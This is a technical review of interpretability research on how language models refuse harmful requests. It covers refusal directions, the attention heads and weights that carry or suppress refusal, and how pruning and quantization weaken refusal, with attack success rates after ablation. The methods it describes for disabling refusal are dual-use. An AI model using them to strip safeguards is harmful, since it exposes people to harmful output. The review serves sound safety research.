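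If the two signals are separate, the model must convert the first into the second. Attention heads must carry information about the request from the instruction to the template tokens, and later layers must turn it into a high score for "I cannot". A fault in either step could stop the refusal without changing the activations at the instruction. Even a slight weakening of the signal could stop the refusal if the signal no longer outweighs the tendency to answer.

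Something similar happens in languages with less training data. For *Minionese*, a workshop paper on jailbreaks in 18 languages, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three chat models. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, the classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often complied with the harmful ones. In the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the distinction largely disappeared in the later layers. The paper attributes the compliance in the first group of languages to activations that don't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

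A classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use, so its success doesn't prove that the model was close to refusing. The failure here also came from the input, not from changed weights. But the failure does show that a check for harm detection can pass even when the model complies. After compression, such a check would test whether the model still detects harm, but not whether it refuses.

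### Is refusal repeated across layers?

Difference-in-means gives a direction at every layer, and removing any one of several may suppress refusal. An informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, published only as a forum post, compared three ways of removing these directions on 100 harmful requests. Removing layer 12's direction at every layer gave an attack success rate of 97%. Removing each layer's own direction also gave 97%, and removing each layer's own direction at every layer except layer 12 gave 98%. The author concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

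A simpler explanation for the result is that anything layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 13, where the experiment removes it. Skipping one layer therefore leaves the signal in place only briefly. The experiment shows that the intervention doesn't depend on layer 12, but a test of redundancy would have to remove the signal at one point and then let later layers rebuild it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing difference-in-means directions from several layers was no more effective than removing one, which also suggests that these directions mostly follow a single signal through the network.

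There is some evidence that when components involved in refusal are suppressed, others can compensate. Joad and colleagues cite work that found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If later layers can rebuild the signal, damage to only one layer may have little effect on refusal. Quantization usually alters most layers at once, so compensation would protect less against quantization than against the removal of a single layer.

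### Different training, different mechanisms

The comparisons so far used chat models as their developers trained them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained refusal into three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained versions of each model using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that reason about safety before deciding, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for every version.

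All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from one another's. In every model, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle or later layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually after training with reasoning.

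Nguyen and colleagues also tested individual components by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and measures the change in refusal. In the fine-tuned Llama, the largest effect came from a single attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP block in layer 31, which promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three training methods. Protecting attention heads to preserve refusal might therefore work in one model but miss most of the mechanism in another.

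The training method may not explain all of this. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 examples, compared with 20,000 for fine-tuning. The resulting models also behaved differently. Attack success on StrongREJECT prompts in Llama was 34.3% after fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. If a model reasons before answering, whether it will refuse may not be determined by the end of the prompt, which could by itself change the measured direction. Resampling the prompts also gave rather unstable rankings of components in Gemma, with rank correlations of 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO.

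Even so, the results suggest that a refusal direction should be taken from the exact model being compressed, not from another version of it. Choosing where to preserve the direction is also difficult, because the layers where it is largest are not always those where patching has the largest effect. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the direction in layers 22 to 26, where it was largest, lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points when it was added in the five layers with the largest patching effects.

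### One handle or a full description?

Most of these findings are compatible with the original experiments, which showed that one direction can be used to control refusal under the conditions tested. A cone contains more such directions. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier stage of the same process, and Joad and colleagues show how far one direction's control extends beyond harmful requests. However, the later work rules out the stronger claim that one vector completely describes how a model refuses.

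If a compressed model still refuses, a new search will probably find some direction that controls refusal, whether or not the original mechanism survived. To show that the original direction still works, researchers would have to remove that same direction from the compressed model. This is straightforward after quantization, which leaves the activation space the same size, but a smaller student model may have activations with a different number of dimensions. A successful test would still leave the other directions in the cone untested.

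The one real disagreement is about whether several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that they do, while Joad and colleagues explain their directions as different mixtures of one shared core. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Wollschläger's group studied optimized directions for harmful requests and Joad's group studied averages over many kinds of refusal. Both could be right if the core itself has several independent parts. A good way to test this would be to express the independent directions in terms of the shared features.

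If refusal has one shared core, protecting it during compression should preserve most kinds of refusal, and testing a few kinds would be a reasonable guide to the others. If the mechanisms are independent, each needs its own test, and nobody knows how many there are. Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out further regions of activation space that also control refusal.

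## Which attention heads carry refusal, and how firm is the evidence?

Attention heads are a likely source of the refusal direction in the residual stream, because only they can carry information about a request to the template tokens after it, where most studies measure refusal. Researchers have searched for these heads in several ways. Three of the searches covered Llama-2 7B Chat, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and they found mostly different heads.

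### Copying head outputs from a harmful prompt

*Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post that predates the single-direction paper, used activation patching on Llama-2 7B Chat. Its authors wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a…", so that only the object differed ("bomb" or "pie"). They measured refusal at the last position of the prompt:

refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

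They copied single activations from a harmful run into a harmless one and recorded how much the score rose. Copying the residual stream at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn had a large effect in layers 5 to 15. When they copied it at layer 9, the model declined to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about pies, so the copied activation conveyed that the request was harmful but not that it was about a bomb.

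Most of the effect at that token came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads passed the authors' threshold. Copying only these six heads' outputs produced a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help with the pie but wouldn't give a recipe involving drugs or underage labor. Doubling the six outputs produced a full refusal, but doubled outputs may lie outside the range that the heads produce on real prompts.

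The reverse test failed. On a harmful prompt, the model still refused strongly when the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and again when they ablated the heads in a separate run. They concluded that the heads can induce refusal but aren't necessary for it. Subtracting the heads' average direction from the residual stream in the same layers did stop a refusal. This doesn't contradict the failed test, because subtraction also cancels any similar signal from other components and can push an activation past its normal harmless value.

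The evidence consists of sample replies to prompts of one form, with no attack success rate (ASR). Four heads appeared with every version of the prompt template, which suggests that the list of heads doesn't depend on one format.

### Ablating one head at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, started from ablation. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request q before and after they disable a head h:

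Ships(q, h) = KL( p(q) ‖ p(q with h disabled) )

The score measures the size of the change in the prediction but not its direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that an aligned model's first prediction on a harmful request is nearly always a refusal, so a large change must mean a move towards compliance. That seems reasonable for most heads, but a head would also score highly if removing it made the model produce nonsense.

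They disabled heads in two ways. "Scaling contribution" multiplies the head's value matrix by a tiny number, which reduces its output to almost zero. "Undifferentiated attention" does the same to the query or key matrix, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens but still adds a vector to the residual stream.

Flattening attention in the highest-scoring head for each request raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2 7B Chat from 0.04 to 0.64, and that of Vicuna 7B, also fine-tuned from the Llama-2 base, from 0.27 to 0.55. These runs used a generic "Query" and "Answer" frame instead of Llama-2's chat template. With the official template and a short system prompt, the ASR of Llama-2 Chat rose from 0 to somewhat more than 0.3, so a large effect remains in the format Meta trained the model to use.

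Choosing a new head for every request doesn't show that any head matters in general. Zhou and colleagues therefore extended the score to a whole set of requests. They stack the last layer's activations for all the requests into a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of extracting the main patterns from a matrix. They then repeat this with a head disabled and add up the angles between the old and new patterns:

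Ships(Q, h) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φᵣ

If the score uses only one pattern and disabling the head turns that pattern by 60 degrees, the score is about 1.05 radians. Head 26 in layer 2 scored highest. Flattening it alone raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench. The team also flattened all 1,024 heads one by one, and most had a negligible effect.

Their group search, Sahara, starts with the best single head, then repeatedly tests each remaining head and adds the one that gives the group the highest score. Finding a group of three takes about 3,070 evaluations in this model, compared with 178 million to test every possible trio. Flattening three heads, which hold about 0.018% of the parameters, brought the ASR to 0.72. Larger groups had less effect because the model began to produce meaningless strings, which the evaluation counted as failed attacks. Because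 the search adds one head at a time, it may miss a pair of heads that can stand in for each other, since disabling either one alone changes little.

The ablation also made the model less likely to back out of a reply that had begun to comply. When Zhou and colleagues started the reply with "Sure, here is", the intact model often corrected itself partway through, which kept the ASR on AdvBench at 0.35. Flattening raised it to 0.68. Scores on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell only a little. However, when a long system prompt told the ablated model to stay harmless and the user made a harmful request, the model repeated part of the system prompt instead of answering or refusing, so flattening a head evidently disturbs more than the decision to refuse.

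### Projecting heads onto the refusal direction

Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation (RDSHA), from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, uses the difference-in-means direction r. For each harmful prompt, it takes the vector O that a head adds at the last token and measures how far it extends along r:

s = |O · r| / |r|

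If r = (3, 4), which has length 5, a head that adds (2, 1) scores 10/5 = 2. A head that adds (−2, −1) also scores 2, because the formula takes the absolute value. The top of the ranking can therefore mix heads that push towards refusal with heads that push against it. The score also measures only what a head writes directly along r, so an early head that supplies information for later components to convert into refusal may score close to zero.

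Huang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each of 50 AdvBench prompts, masked the outputs of the top ones, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. Masking a moderate number of heads substantially raised the rate of harmful replies in all four models they tested: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. In their examples, Qwen 7B wrote a fake news story about a virus with 20 heads masked, and Llama-3 gave instructions for poisoning food with 50 masked. Fifty heads are about 5% of Llama-3's total, and many more than were removed in the Ships experiments.

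In Llama-2, heads 0 and 1 of layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 of layer 16 ranked near the top for all 50 prompts. The summed score of the eight highest-ranked heads was lower on jailbreak prompts than on the plain requests. This drop is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Arditi and colleagues had already found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction, so any score based on that direction should fall.

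Ablating many heads also made the results harder to interpret. Qwen gave replies like "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by…" 4% of the time with 100 heads removed and 46% of the time with 200 removed. A harmfulness judge marks these replies as safe and a phrase matcher counts them as refusals, but Huang and colleagues attribute them to growing incoherence. They found that replies became too short or garbled to use at around 200 removed heads.

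### Detecting harm and writing refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal appear at different token positions, which suggests that different heads might handle them. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2025) distinguishes detection heads, which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, from refusal heads, which contribute to the model's tendency to refuse them. Amplifying both kinds in Llama-3 raised the share of safe replies from 77% to 99% against GCG, an attack that optimizes a suffix, and from 15% to 99% against a stronger attack called ADV-LLM.

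These figures show that scaling the chosen heads can increase safety. They don't separate the contributions of the two kinds of head, because the experiment scaled both together. The result also needs an accompanying measure of over-refusal.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests the division between detection heads and refusal heads more exactly. It compares pairs of prompts that differ by one word and identifies detection heads as those whose attention to that word increases most when it is harmful. To find refusal heads, it computes a refusal direction from paired replies and selects heads whose output has a large positive alignment with it. Requiring positive alignment avoids RDSHA's problem of mixing heads with opposite effects. The paper also finds individual neurons that align with the direction, so heads are only part of the circuit it describes.

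A head can attend to the word "bomb" without affecting refusal, perhaps because it tracks the object of the sentence or picks out unusual words. Only an intervention can show whether a detection head matters for refusal.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads appear to work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the last layer's activations to predict refusal, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. Well-aligned models showed little or no such drop.

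To find the cause, Yin and colleagues took the vector Δh that a single head adds to the stream at the drop and passed it through the probe on its own:

s = W · Δh + b

W is the probe's learned weights, and b is a constant that is the same for every head, so the ranking depends only on W · Δh. A small set of heads, mainly in deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions. The researchers call these refusal-suppression heads.

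Ablating the suppression heads made the models refuse more, as expected. Before ablation, two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, complied with about a third of JailbreakBench requests. The paper reports that ablating 3% of the heads brought harmful output below 10%. It does not make clear whether this means 3% of the suppression heads or the most suppressive 3% of all heads. The second reading would mean about 31 heads in the Llama model.

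Some of this improvement could come from general damage to the model, because a judge marks incoherent text as safe. That error favors the hypothesis here, whereas in RDSHA's experiments it counts against the hypothesis, since garbled replies lower the rate of harmful ones. Yin and colleagues warn that removing many heads can make generation collapse, so they used only the smaller cutoffs when generating replies. They also rescaled the remaining output to keep its size stable.

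The probe may not measure refusal cleanly. Its positive examples were refusals of harmful prompts and its negative examples were answers to harmless prompts, so it could have learned to detect harmfulness instead. Harmful output still fell, whichever of the two the probe detects. Separate evidence that such heads exist comes from the Llama model that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned, where activation patching showed the largest effect in a head that worked against refusal.

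### Do different methods pick the same heads?

In Llama-2 7B Chat, the top heads from the three methods lie in different layers.

| Method | What the score measures | Most prominent heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (*Refusal mechanisms*) | Rise in "Sorry" over "Sure" when a harmful prompt's head output replaces a harmless one's | Six heads in layers 5–10 |
| Ships with flattened attention (Zhou and colleagues) | Change in last-layer activations on harmful requests | Head 26 in layer 2 |
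| RDSHA (Huang and colleagues) | Size of the head's output along the refusal direction | Heads 0 and 1 in layer 12, heads 0 and 30 in layer 16 |

The comparison covers only the most prominent heads, and longer lists might overlap more. Still, Huang and colleagues note that their heads are in middle and later layers, unlike the heads Zhou and colleagues found in early layers.

The ablation method alone can change which heads appear to carry refusal. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-2 7B Chat by flattening their attention and, separately, by silencing their outputs, and the two top-ten lists had minimal overlap. The list from flattening attention was more consistent across sets of harmful requests.

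*First Token Matters* (2026) estimates how much each connection between components contributes to refusal, then adds up the positive scores of the connections leaving each head. It selects 200 heads in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about a fifth of all the heads in the Llama model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selects heads in reasoning models by how strongly they attend to an empty thinking section, and finds the most influential ones in the lower layers. Because the definitions differ so much, one paper's "refusal heads" can't be used to check another's.

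Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models. However, they ranked the heads by where each one attends rather than by its effect.

### Why the results disagree

The ablation method probably explains a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues silenced the heads that ranked highest across a whole set of requests, the ASR of Llama-2 7B Chat rose by an average of 0.02 on MaliciousInstruct and did not rise on JailbreakBench. Flattening attention instead raised it by an average of 0.68 and 0.63, respectively. Each ablation produced its own ranking, so the two tests used different heads, but the gap is very large. Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that safety heads matter because they extract critical information from the prompt, which flat attention prevents.

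That explanation leaves a puzzle, because a silenced head doesn't deliver any information either. Suppose a head normally puts 91% of its attention on a first token that contributes nothing, and 3% on each of three other tokens that each contribute 4 along some direction. Its output is 0.36. Silencing the head changes the output to 0, but flattening its attention changes it to 3. The flattened head now adds a signal that the rest of the network rarely receives from it, which could stop the refusal. If so, flattening head 26 in layer 2 would break refusal through interference, and the model might still refuse without that head. Silencing only that head and reporting the ASR would help to test this.

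This distinction helps reconcile the findings on Llama-2. Silencing a few fixed heads had little effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and in the forum post, similar to the negative result in the three other models. Silencing three heads chosen separately for each request had more effect, raising the ASR by 0.32 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.41 on JailbreakBench. RDSHA also chooses heads for each prompt, but removes dozens. The heads that matter may therefore vary with the request, or silencing a small fixed group may leave enough other heads to produce a refusal.

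Silencing a head may also have little effect because of self-repair, in which later components make up for the missing one. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 10 points, and one head supplies 3 of them. If later heads add 2.5 when that head is removed, the lead falls only to 9.5, which makes the head look much less important than it is. Yin and colleagues list self-repair as one of the limits of their own ablations, citing earlier work on it in language models.

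However, refusal can survive the loss of a head without any repair. In the same example, if no other component reacts, the lead falls from 10 to 7 and the model still refuses. Counting lost refusals doesn't distinguish the two cases. Researchers would have to compare the fall in the lead with the head's direct contribution, and none of the ablation results described here includes that comparison. A model left with a lead of 7 can take less further damage from compression before it stops refusing than one whose lead has been repaired to 9.5.

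The findings also depend on the model. In Vicuna, flattening the top-ranked head raised the ASR by only 0.13 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.24 on JailbreakBench, and the effects of silencing and flattening were more similar than in Llama-2. Searching only the heads will also find less in models that rely mostly on MLP blocks, as Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen versions did. Reasoning models may have additional heads with no role in Llama-2, since the heads that Yin and colleagues describe act at the end of the chain of thought.

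Some of the lists may differ because the heads on them do different jobs. *Refusal mechanisms* proposes that early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute whether it is harmful, and later layers turn this into a refusal. The three sets of heads in Llama-2 can be fitted to that order, with layer 2 picking out parts of the request, layers 5 to 10 carrying harmfulness to the template tokens, and layers 12 and 16 writing along the refusal direction at the last token. Nobody has tested whether they work as a single chain. A test would disable the layer 2 head, check whether the later heads' outputs along the refusal direction fall, and then restore those outputs to see whether refusal returns.

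### How stable is a "refusal head"?

Each method produces a fairly stable list of heads. The same four RDSHA heads recur across 50 requests, four patched heads recur across prompt templates, and the top-ten Ships lists for Llama-2 7B Chat and Vicuna overlap substantially. Those two models were trained separately from the same base model, so the overlap suggests that whatever Ships detects was largely in place before refusal training.

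Zhou and colleagues loaded the base model's attention weights into an aligned chat model and left everything else unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model. Safety training therefore seems to work more by adjusting other parts of the network to respond to distinctions the heads already made than by changing the heads. If so, compression could leave a head intact and still break refusal by changing the components that respond to its output.

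Several kinds of intervention on attention heads change what models do, which is good evidence that heads take part in refusal. The evidence that refusal depends on a small, fixed set of heads is much weaker. A "refusal head" is best defined relative to the test that selected it, including the model, prompts, token position and type of ablation. A study claiming that compression preserved a model's refusal heads would need to state that test and repeat it on the compressed model.

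## What happens to refusal when a model is pruned?

Magnitude pruning removes a model's smallest weights. Wanda removes those with the lowest scores, where the score multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input it receives:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Xⱼ lists the values that input j takes while the model processes some calibration text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has length 1, while another weight is 0.1 and its input has length 20. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input's length, which gives scores of 0.5 and 2, so it would remove the 0.5 weight first. But if the 0.1 weight's input is strong only on harmful requests, its length might be only 2 on calibration text that contains none. That weight's score would then fall to 0.2, and Wanda would remove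 it first, as magnitude pruning does.

### How few weights safety depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2 7B and 13B Chat for weights that matter for safety but not for general ability. They scored every weight once on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and once on ordinary instructions. Their main score estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero, by multiplying the weight by its loss gradient. They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general ability.

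Deleting the remaining safety weights, less than 3% of the 7B model, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%. Under adversarial attacks, deleting less than 1% was enough. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Excluding the shared weights from the deletion helped preserve accuracy, which fell to about 0.35 when the top safety weights were deleted without that step. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a comparable loss of refusal after removing about 2,600 times fewer weights.

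The results are less informative about attention heads. More than half of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model could separate harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet pruning the heads that did this best damaged safety less than deleting the selected weights did, at the same level of accuracy. Safety and general ability also overlapped less in the MLP blocks than in attention.

These experiments remove safety weights deliberately, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights with low scores. The weights that Wei and colleagues removed only had to rank outside the top few percent for general ability, so many of them might survive when Wanda removes the lowest-scoring half. The result shows that pruning could destroy refusal with little loss of other abilities, but not that it usually does.

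Protecting those weights may not be enough if developers fine-tune the model afterwards. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 harmless examples, the ASR rose to 94%. With the most safety-relevant 67% of the weights frozen, it still reached 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

### Pruned models compared with quantized ones

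*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) is the standard reference for the claim that pruning harms safety more than quantization. Hong, Duan and colleagues compressed three 13B models, Llama-2, Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna, to about half their size and scored them on eight dimensions, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. For pruning, they zeroed two weights in every group of four, a pattern that graphics processors can process faster. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits lowered every score by less than 3 points out of 100, while pruning lowered at least three scores by more than 5 points. Llama-2 Chat stayed within 5 points of its original scores even at 4 bits, but one 3-bit version lost about 50 points on toxicity.

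However, this study doesn't directly measure refusal of harmful requests. Its "refusal rate" counts any answer outside the expected set, such as a reply that neither agrees nor disagrees with a stereotype, so it also includes confused answers. *LLMCBench* (2024) also scores quantized models above 95 and pruned ones below 95, but again on a combined measure of trustworthiness.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports more direct figures among its baselines. It pruned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods, including SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

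| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak ASR (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7 | 80.1 |
| Wanda, 20% of weights removed | 9.3 | 79.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 17.3 | 68.5 |
| SparseGPT, two in every four removed | 25.0 | 39.5 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The magnitude-pruned model has the lowest ASR only because it barely works. The SparseGPT models can still answer questions, so their results are better evidence of lost refusal. Those results suggest that light pruning does little harm to refusal, but removing half the weights can double or triple the ASR.

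*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts replies into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. Under Wanda pruning, safety changed sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, the share of weights set to zero. A 4-bit version kept coherent refusals at 33.9%, with only 1.9% of replies incoherent. In the model pruned to 50% sparsity, ablating 30 components marked as safety-critical gave a refusal rate of 32.5%, against 32.6% for random components. The remaining refusals therefore didn't depend specifically on the marked components.

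Pruning can also make models safer. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that moderate Wanda pruning made Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral more resistant to jailbreaks, and that the improvement depended on how safe the model was beforehand. They attribute the improvement to sharper attention and greater sensitivity to artificial jailbreak text. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights with the lowest safety scores slightly improved safety.

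Pruning methods that take safety into account when choosing weights have had mixed success. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) lowered the success rates of four jailbreak attacks on Mistral-7B from 45.7–54.0% to 0.67–21.8%. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Llama-2 7B Chat, with half its weights removed, resisted 91.6% of attacks without a safety prompt. The same pruning improved Vicuna's resistance, but only to 6.3%, so pruning evidently can't add much refusal to a model that had little to begin with.

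### Removing whole layers and retraining

Depth pruning removes entire layers, including their heads and MLP blocks. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) cut two to seven layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed the residual stream least. The models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

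Some of this drop probably reflects lost competence. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software functions. The researchers measured refusal by phrase matching, which doesn't distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones. This method agreed with human labels of refusal on 92% of a sample of replies, but those labels didn't record whether the answers were harmful.

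The team then retrained the pruned models on replies written by the unpruned originals, and the results depended on which data they used. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of safe ones. Retraining on an equal mixture that included safety examples reproduced this over-cautious behavior, while retraining on a mixture without safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of safe ones. A balanced score that averages the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of safe prompts answered barely changes, from 73% for the original to 72% for this last model, even though nearly half the refusals of unsafe prompts were lost.

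A model that refuses after retraining may have relearned refusal from its teacher's replies. Dhoka and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether the model uses any of the original components again.

### Where the refusal direction goes

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) examined the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct. They used two pruning methods, Wanda and magnitude pruning, and two quantization methods, LLM.int8() and AWQ, and report a compression rate of 50% throughout. They ran Wanda with two calibration sets, one from Alpaca without safety-related examples and one containing harmful AdvBench requests with refusals. They left out the magnitude-pruned Llama-3 because it had lost too much performance.

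Chhabra and Khalili computed new candidate directions for each compressed model and selected the best one, as Arditi and colleagues had done for uncompressed models. Every compressed model had a direction that passed both causal tests. They conclude that compressed models retain the original refusal mechanism.

The researchers removed each model's newly selected direction, not the original one, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that some single direction still controls refusal. They also tested on the same 32 validation prompts of each kind that they had used to select the directions.

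In the quantized models, the refusal directions stayed at the original layer and token position and had cosine similarities of 0.99 to 0.996 with the original directions. The pruned models changed more. In the table, token −1 is the last token in the prompt and token −5 is the fifth from the end. The columns after the cosine give attack success rates in percent. "Sampling" is an attack that draws five replies per request with altered generation settings, and the "wrapper" is the pair of markers that normally surrounds a user's instruction.

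| Model | Layer, token | Cosine with original | Plain request, no wrapper | Sampling, with wrapper | Sampling, no wrapper | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 14, −1 | 1 | 16 | 0.6 | 27 | 9 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, refusal data | 12, −5 | 0.351 | 17 | 0 | 26 | 13 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, Alpaca | 14, −5 | 0.539 | 17 | 2.2 | 31.6 | 24 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 12, −5 | 0.337 | 60 | 1.0 | 49.6 | 35 |
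| Llama-3, unpruned | 12, −5 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, refusal data | 13, −5 | 0.732 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, Alpaca | 12, −5 | 0.902 | 4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13 |

The paper lists the original Llama-3 direction at token −5 in three comparisons but at −1 in the one with refusal data. Position −5 is probably right, since Arditi and colleagues also took their Llama-3 direction from that position, the first of five template tokens.

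### Does a moved direction explain lost safety?

Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because pruning lowers safety by moving the refusal direction, while quantization does neither. However, they measured attack success rate (ASR) only in the unpruned models and in pruned models whose direction had changed. For the safety of quantized models, they rely on earlier benchmarks, including that of Hong and colleagues.

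Pruned models whose refusal direction moved further from the original were often safer. Calibrating Wanda on Alpaca kept the direction closer to the original than calibrating it on refusals did, both in Llama-3 (0.90 against 0.73) and in Llama-2 (0.54 against 0.35). But across the two models and four kinds of test, the Alpaca-calibrated models had the higher ASR in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Magnitude pruning and Wanda calibrated on refusals moved Llama-2's direction by nearly the same amount, but the magnitude-pruned model complied with 60% of plain requests and the Wanda-pruned model with 17%.

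Many of the cosines also compare directions from different places. All three pruned versions of Llama-2 have their direction at token −5, while the original's is at −1. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that directions from these two positions might have a low cosine even in the unpruned model. The selection step can also exaggerate the change. Suppose the refusal score is −9.7 after removing the best candidate and −9.6 after removing the runner-up. A small disturbance could reverse their order, and the search would then select a very different direction even though neither candidate had changed much.

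Only one of the five pruned models, the Llama-3 calibrated on Alpaca, has its refusal direction at the same layer and token as the original. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.902, an angle of about 26 degrees, while the directions in the quantized versions of Llama-3 differ from the original by 8 degrees or less. This is reasonable evidence that pruning disturbs the direction more than quantization does. The lower cosines of the other four pruned models are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the directions at the two positions were before pruning.

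The type of calibration data could explain the differences in ASR more simply. Calibrating on refusals of AdvBench requests helps keep the weights active during such refusals, and the test requests also came from AdvBench. General damage probably explains part of the high ASR under magnitude pruning. That version of Llama-2 scored only 54% on a reasoning test where guessing would give about 50%, and its ASR was again measured by phrase matching.

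Compliance also depends heavily on the prompt format. Under the sampling attack, the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 complied 49.6% of the time without the chat wrapper but only 1.0% of the time with it. It still refused almost every time with the wrapper even though its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.337 with the original. A moved direction may contribute to lost safety, but these results don't isolate its effect.

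### Strengthening the original direction

To repair pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili propose Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD). It takes the original model's direction r and changes the matrices through which attention and the MLP block write to the residual stream, in the layer that r came from:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

The repair changes a matrix's output from y to y + α(r·y)r, which amplifies the component the output already had along r. Suppose r = (3, 4), y = (2, 1) and α = 0.02. Then r·y = 10, so the new output is (2, 1) + 0.2 × (3, 4) = (2.6, 1.8), and its component along r grows from 2 to 3. If r were scaled to length 1, the same α would raise that component only from 2 to 2.04. The paper's formula uses the unscaled vector, so the strength of the repair depends on the length of r as well as on α, which was 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP block.

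AIRD lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in 16 of 20 combinations of model and test, left three unchanged and raised one. The largest relative reduction, 41%, occurred twice. Successes fell from 17 to about 10 out of 100 for plain requests to the Llama-2 calibrated on refusals, and from 24 to about 14 for adversarial suffixes on the version calibrated on Alpaca. If the runs are treated as independent samples, these drops are about 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive.

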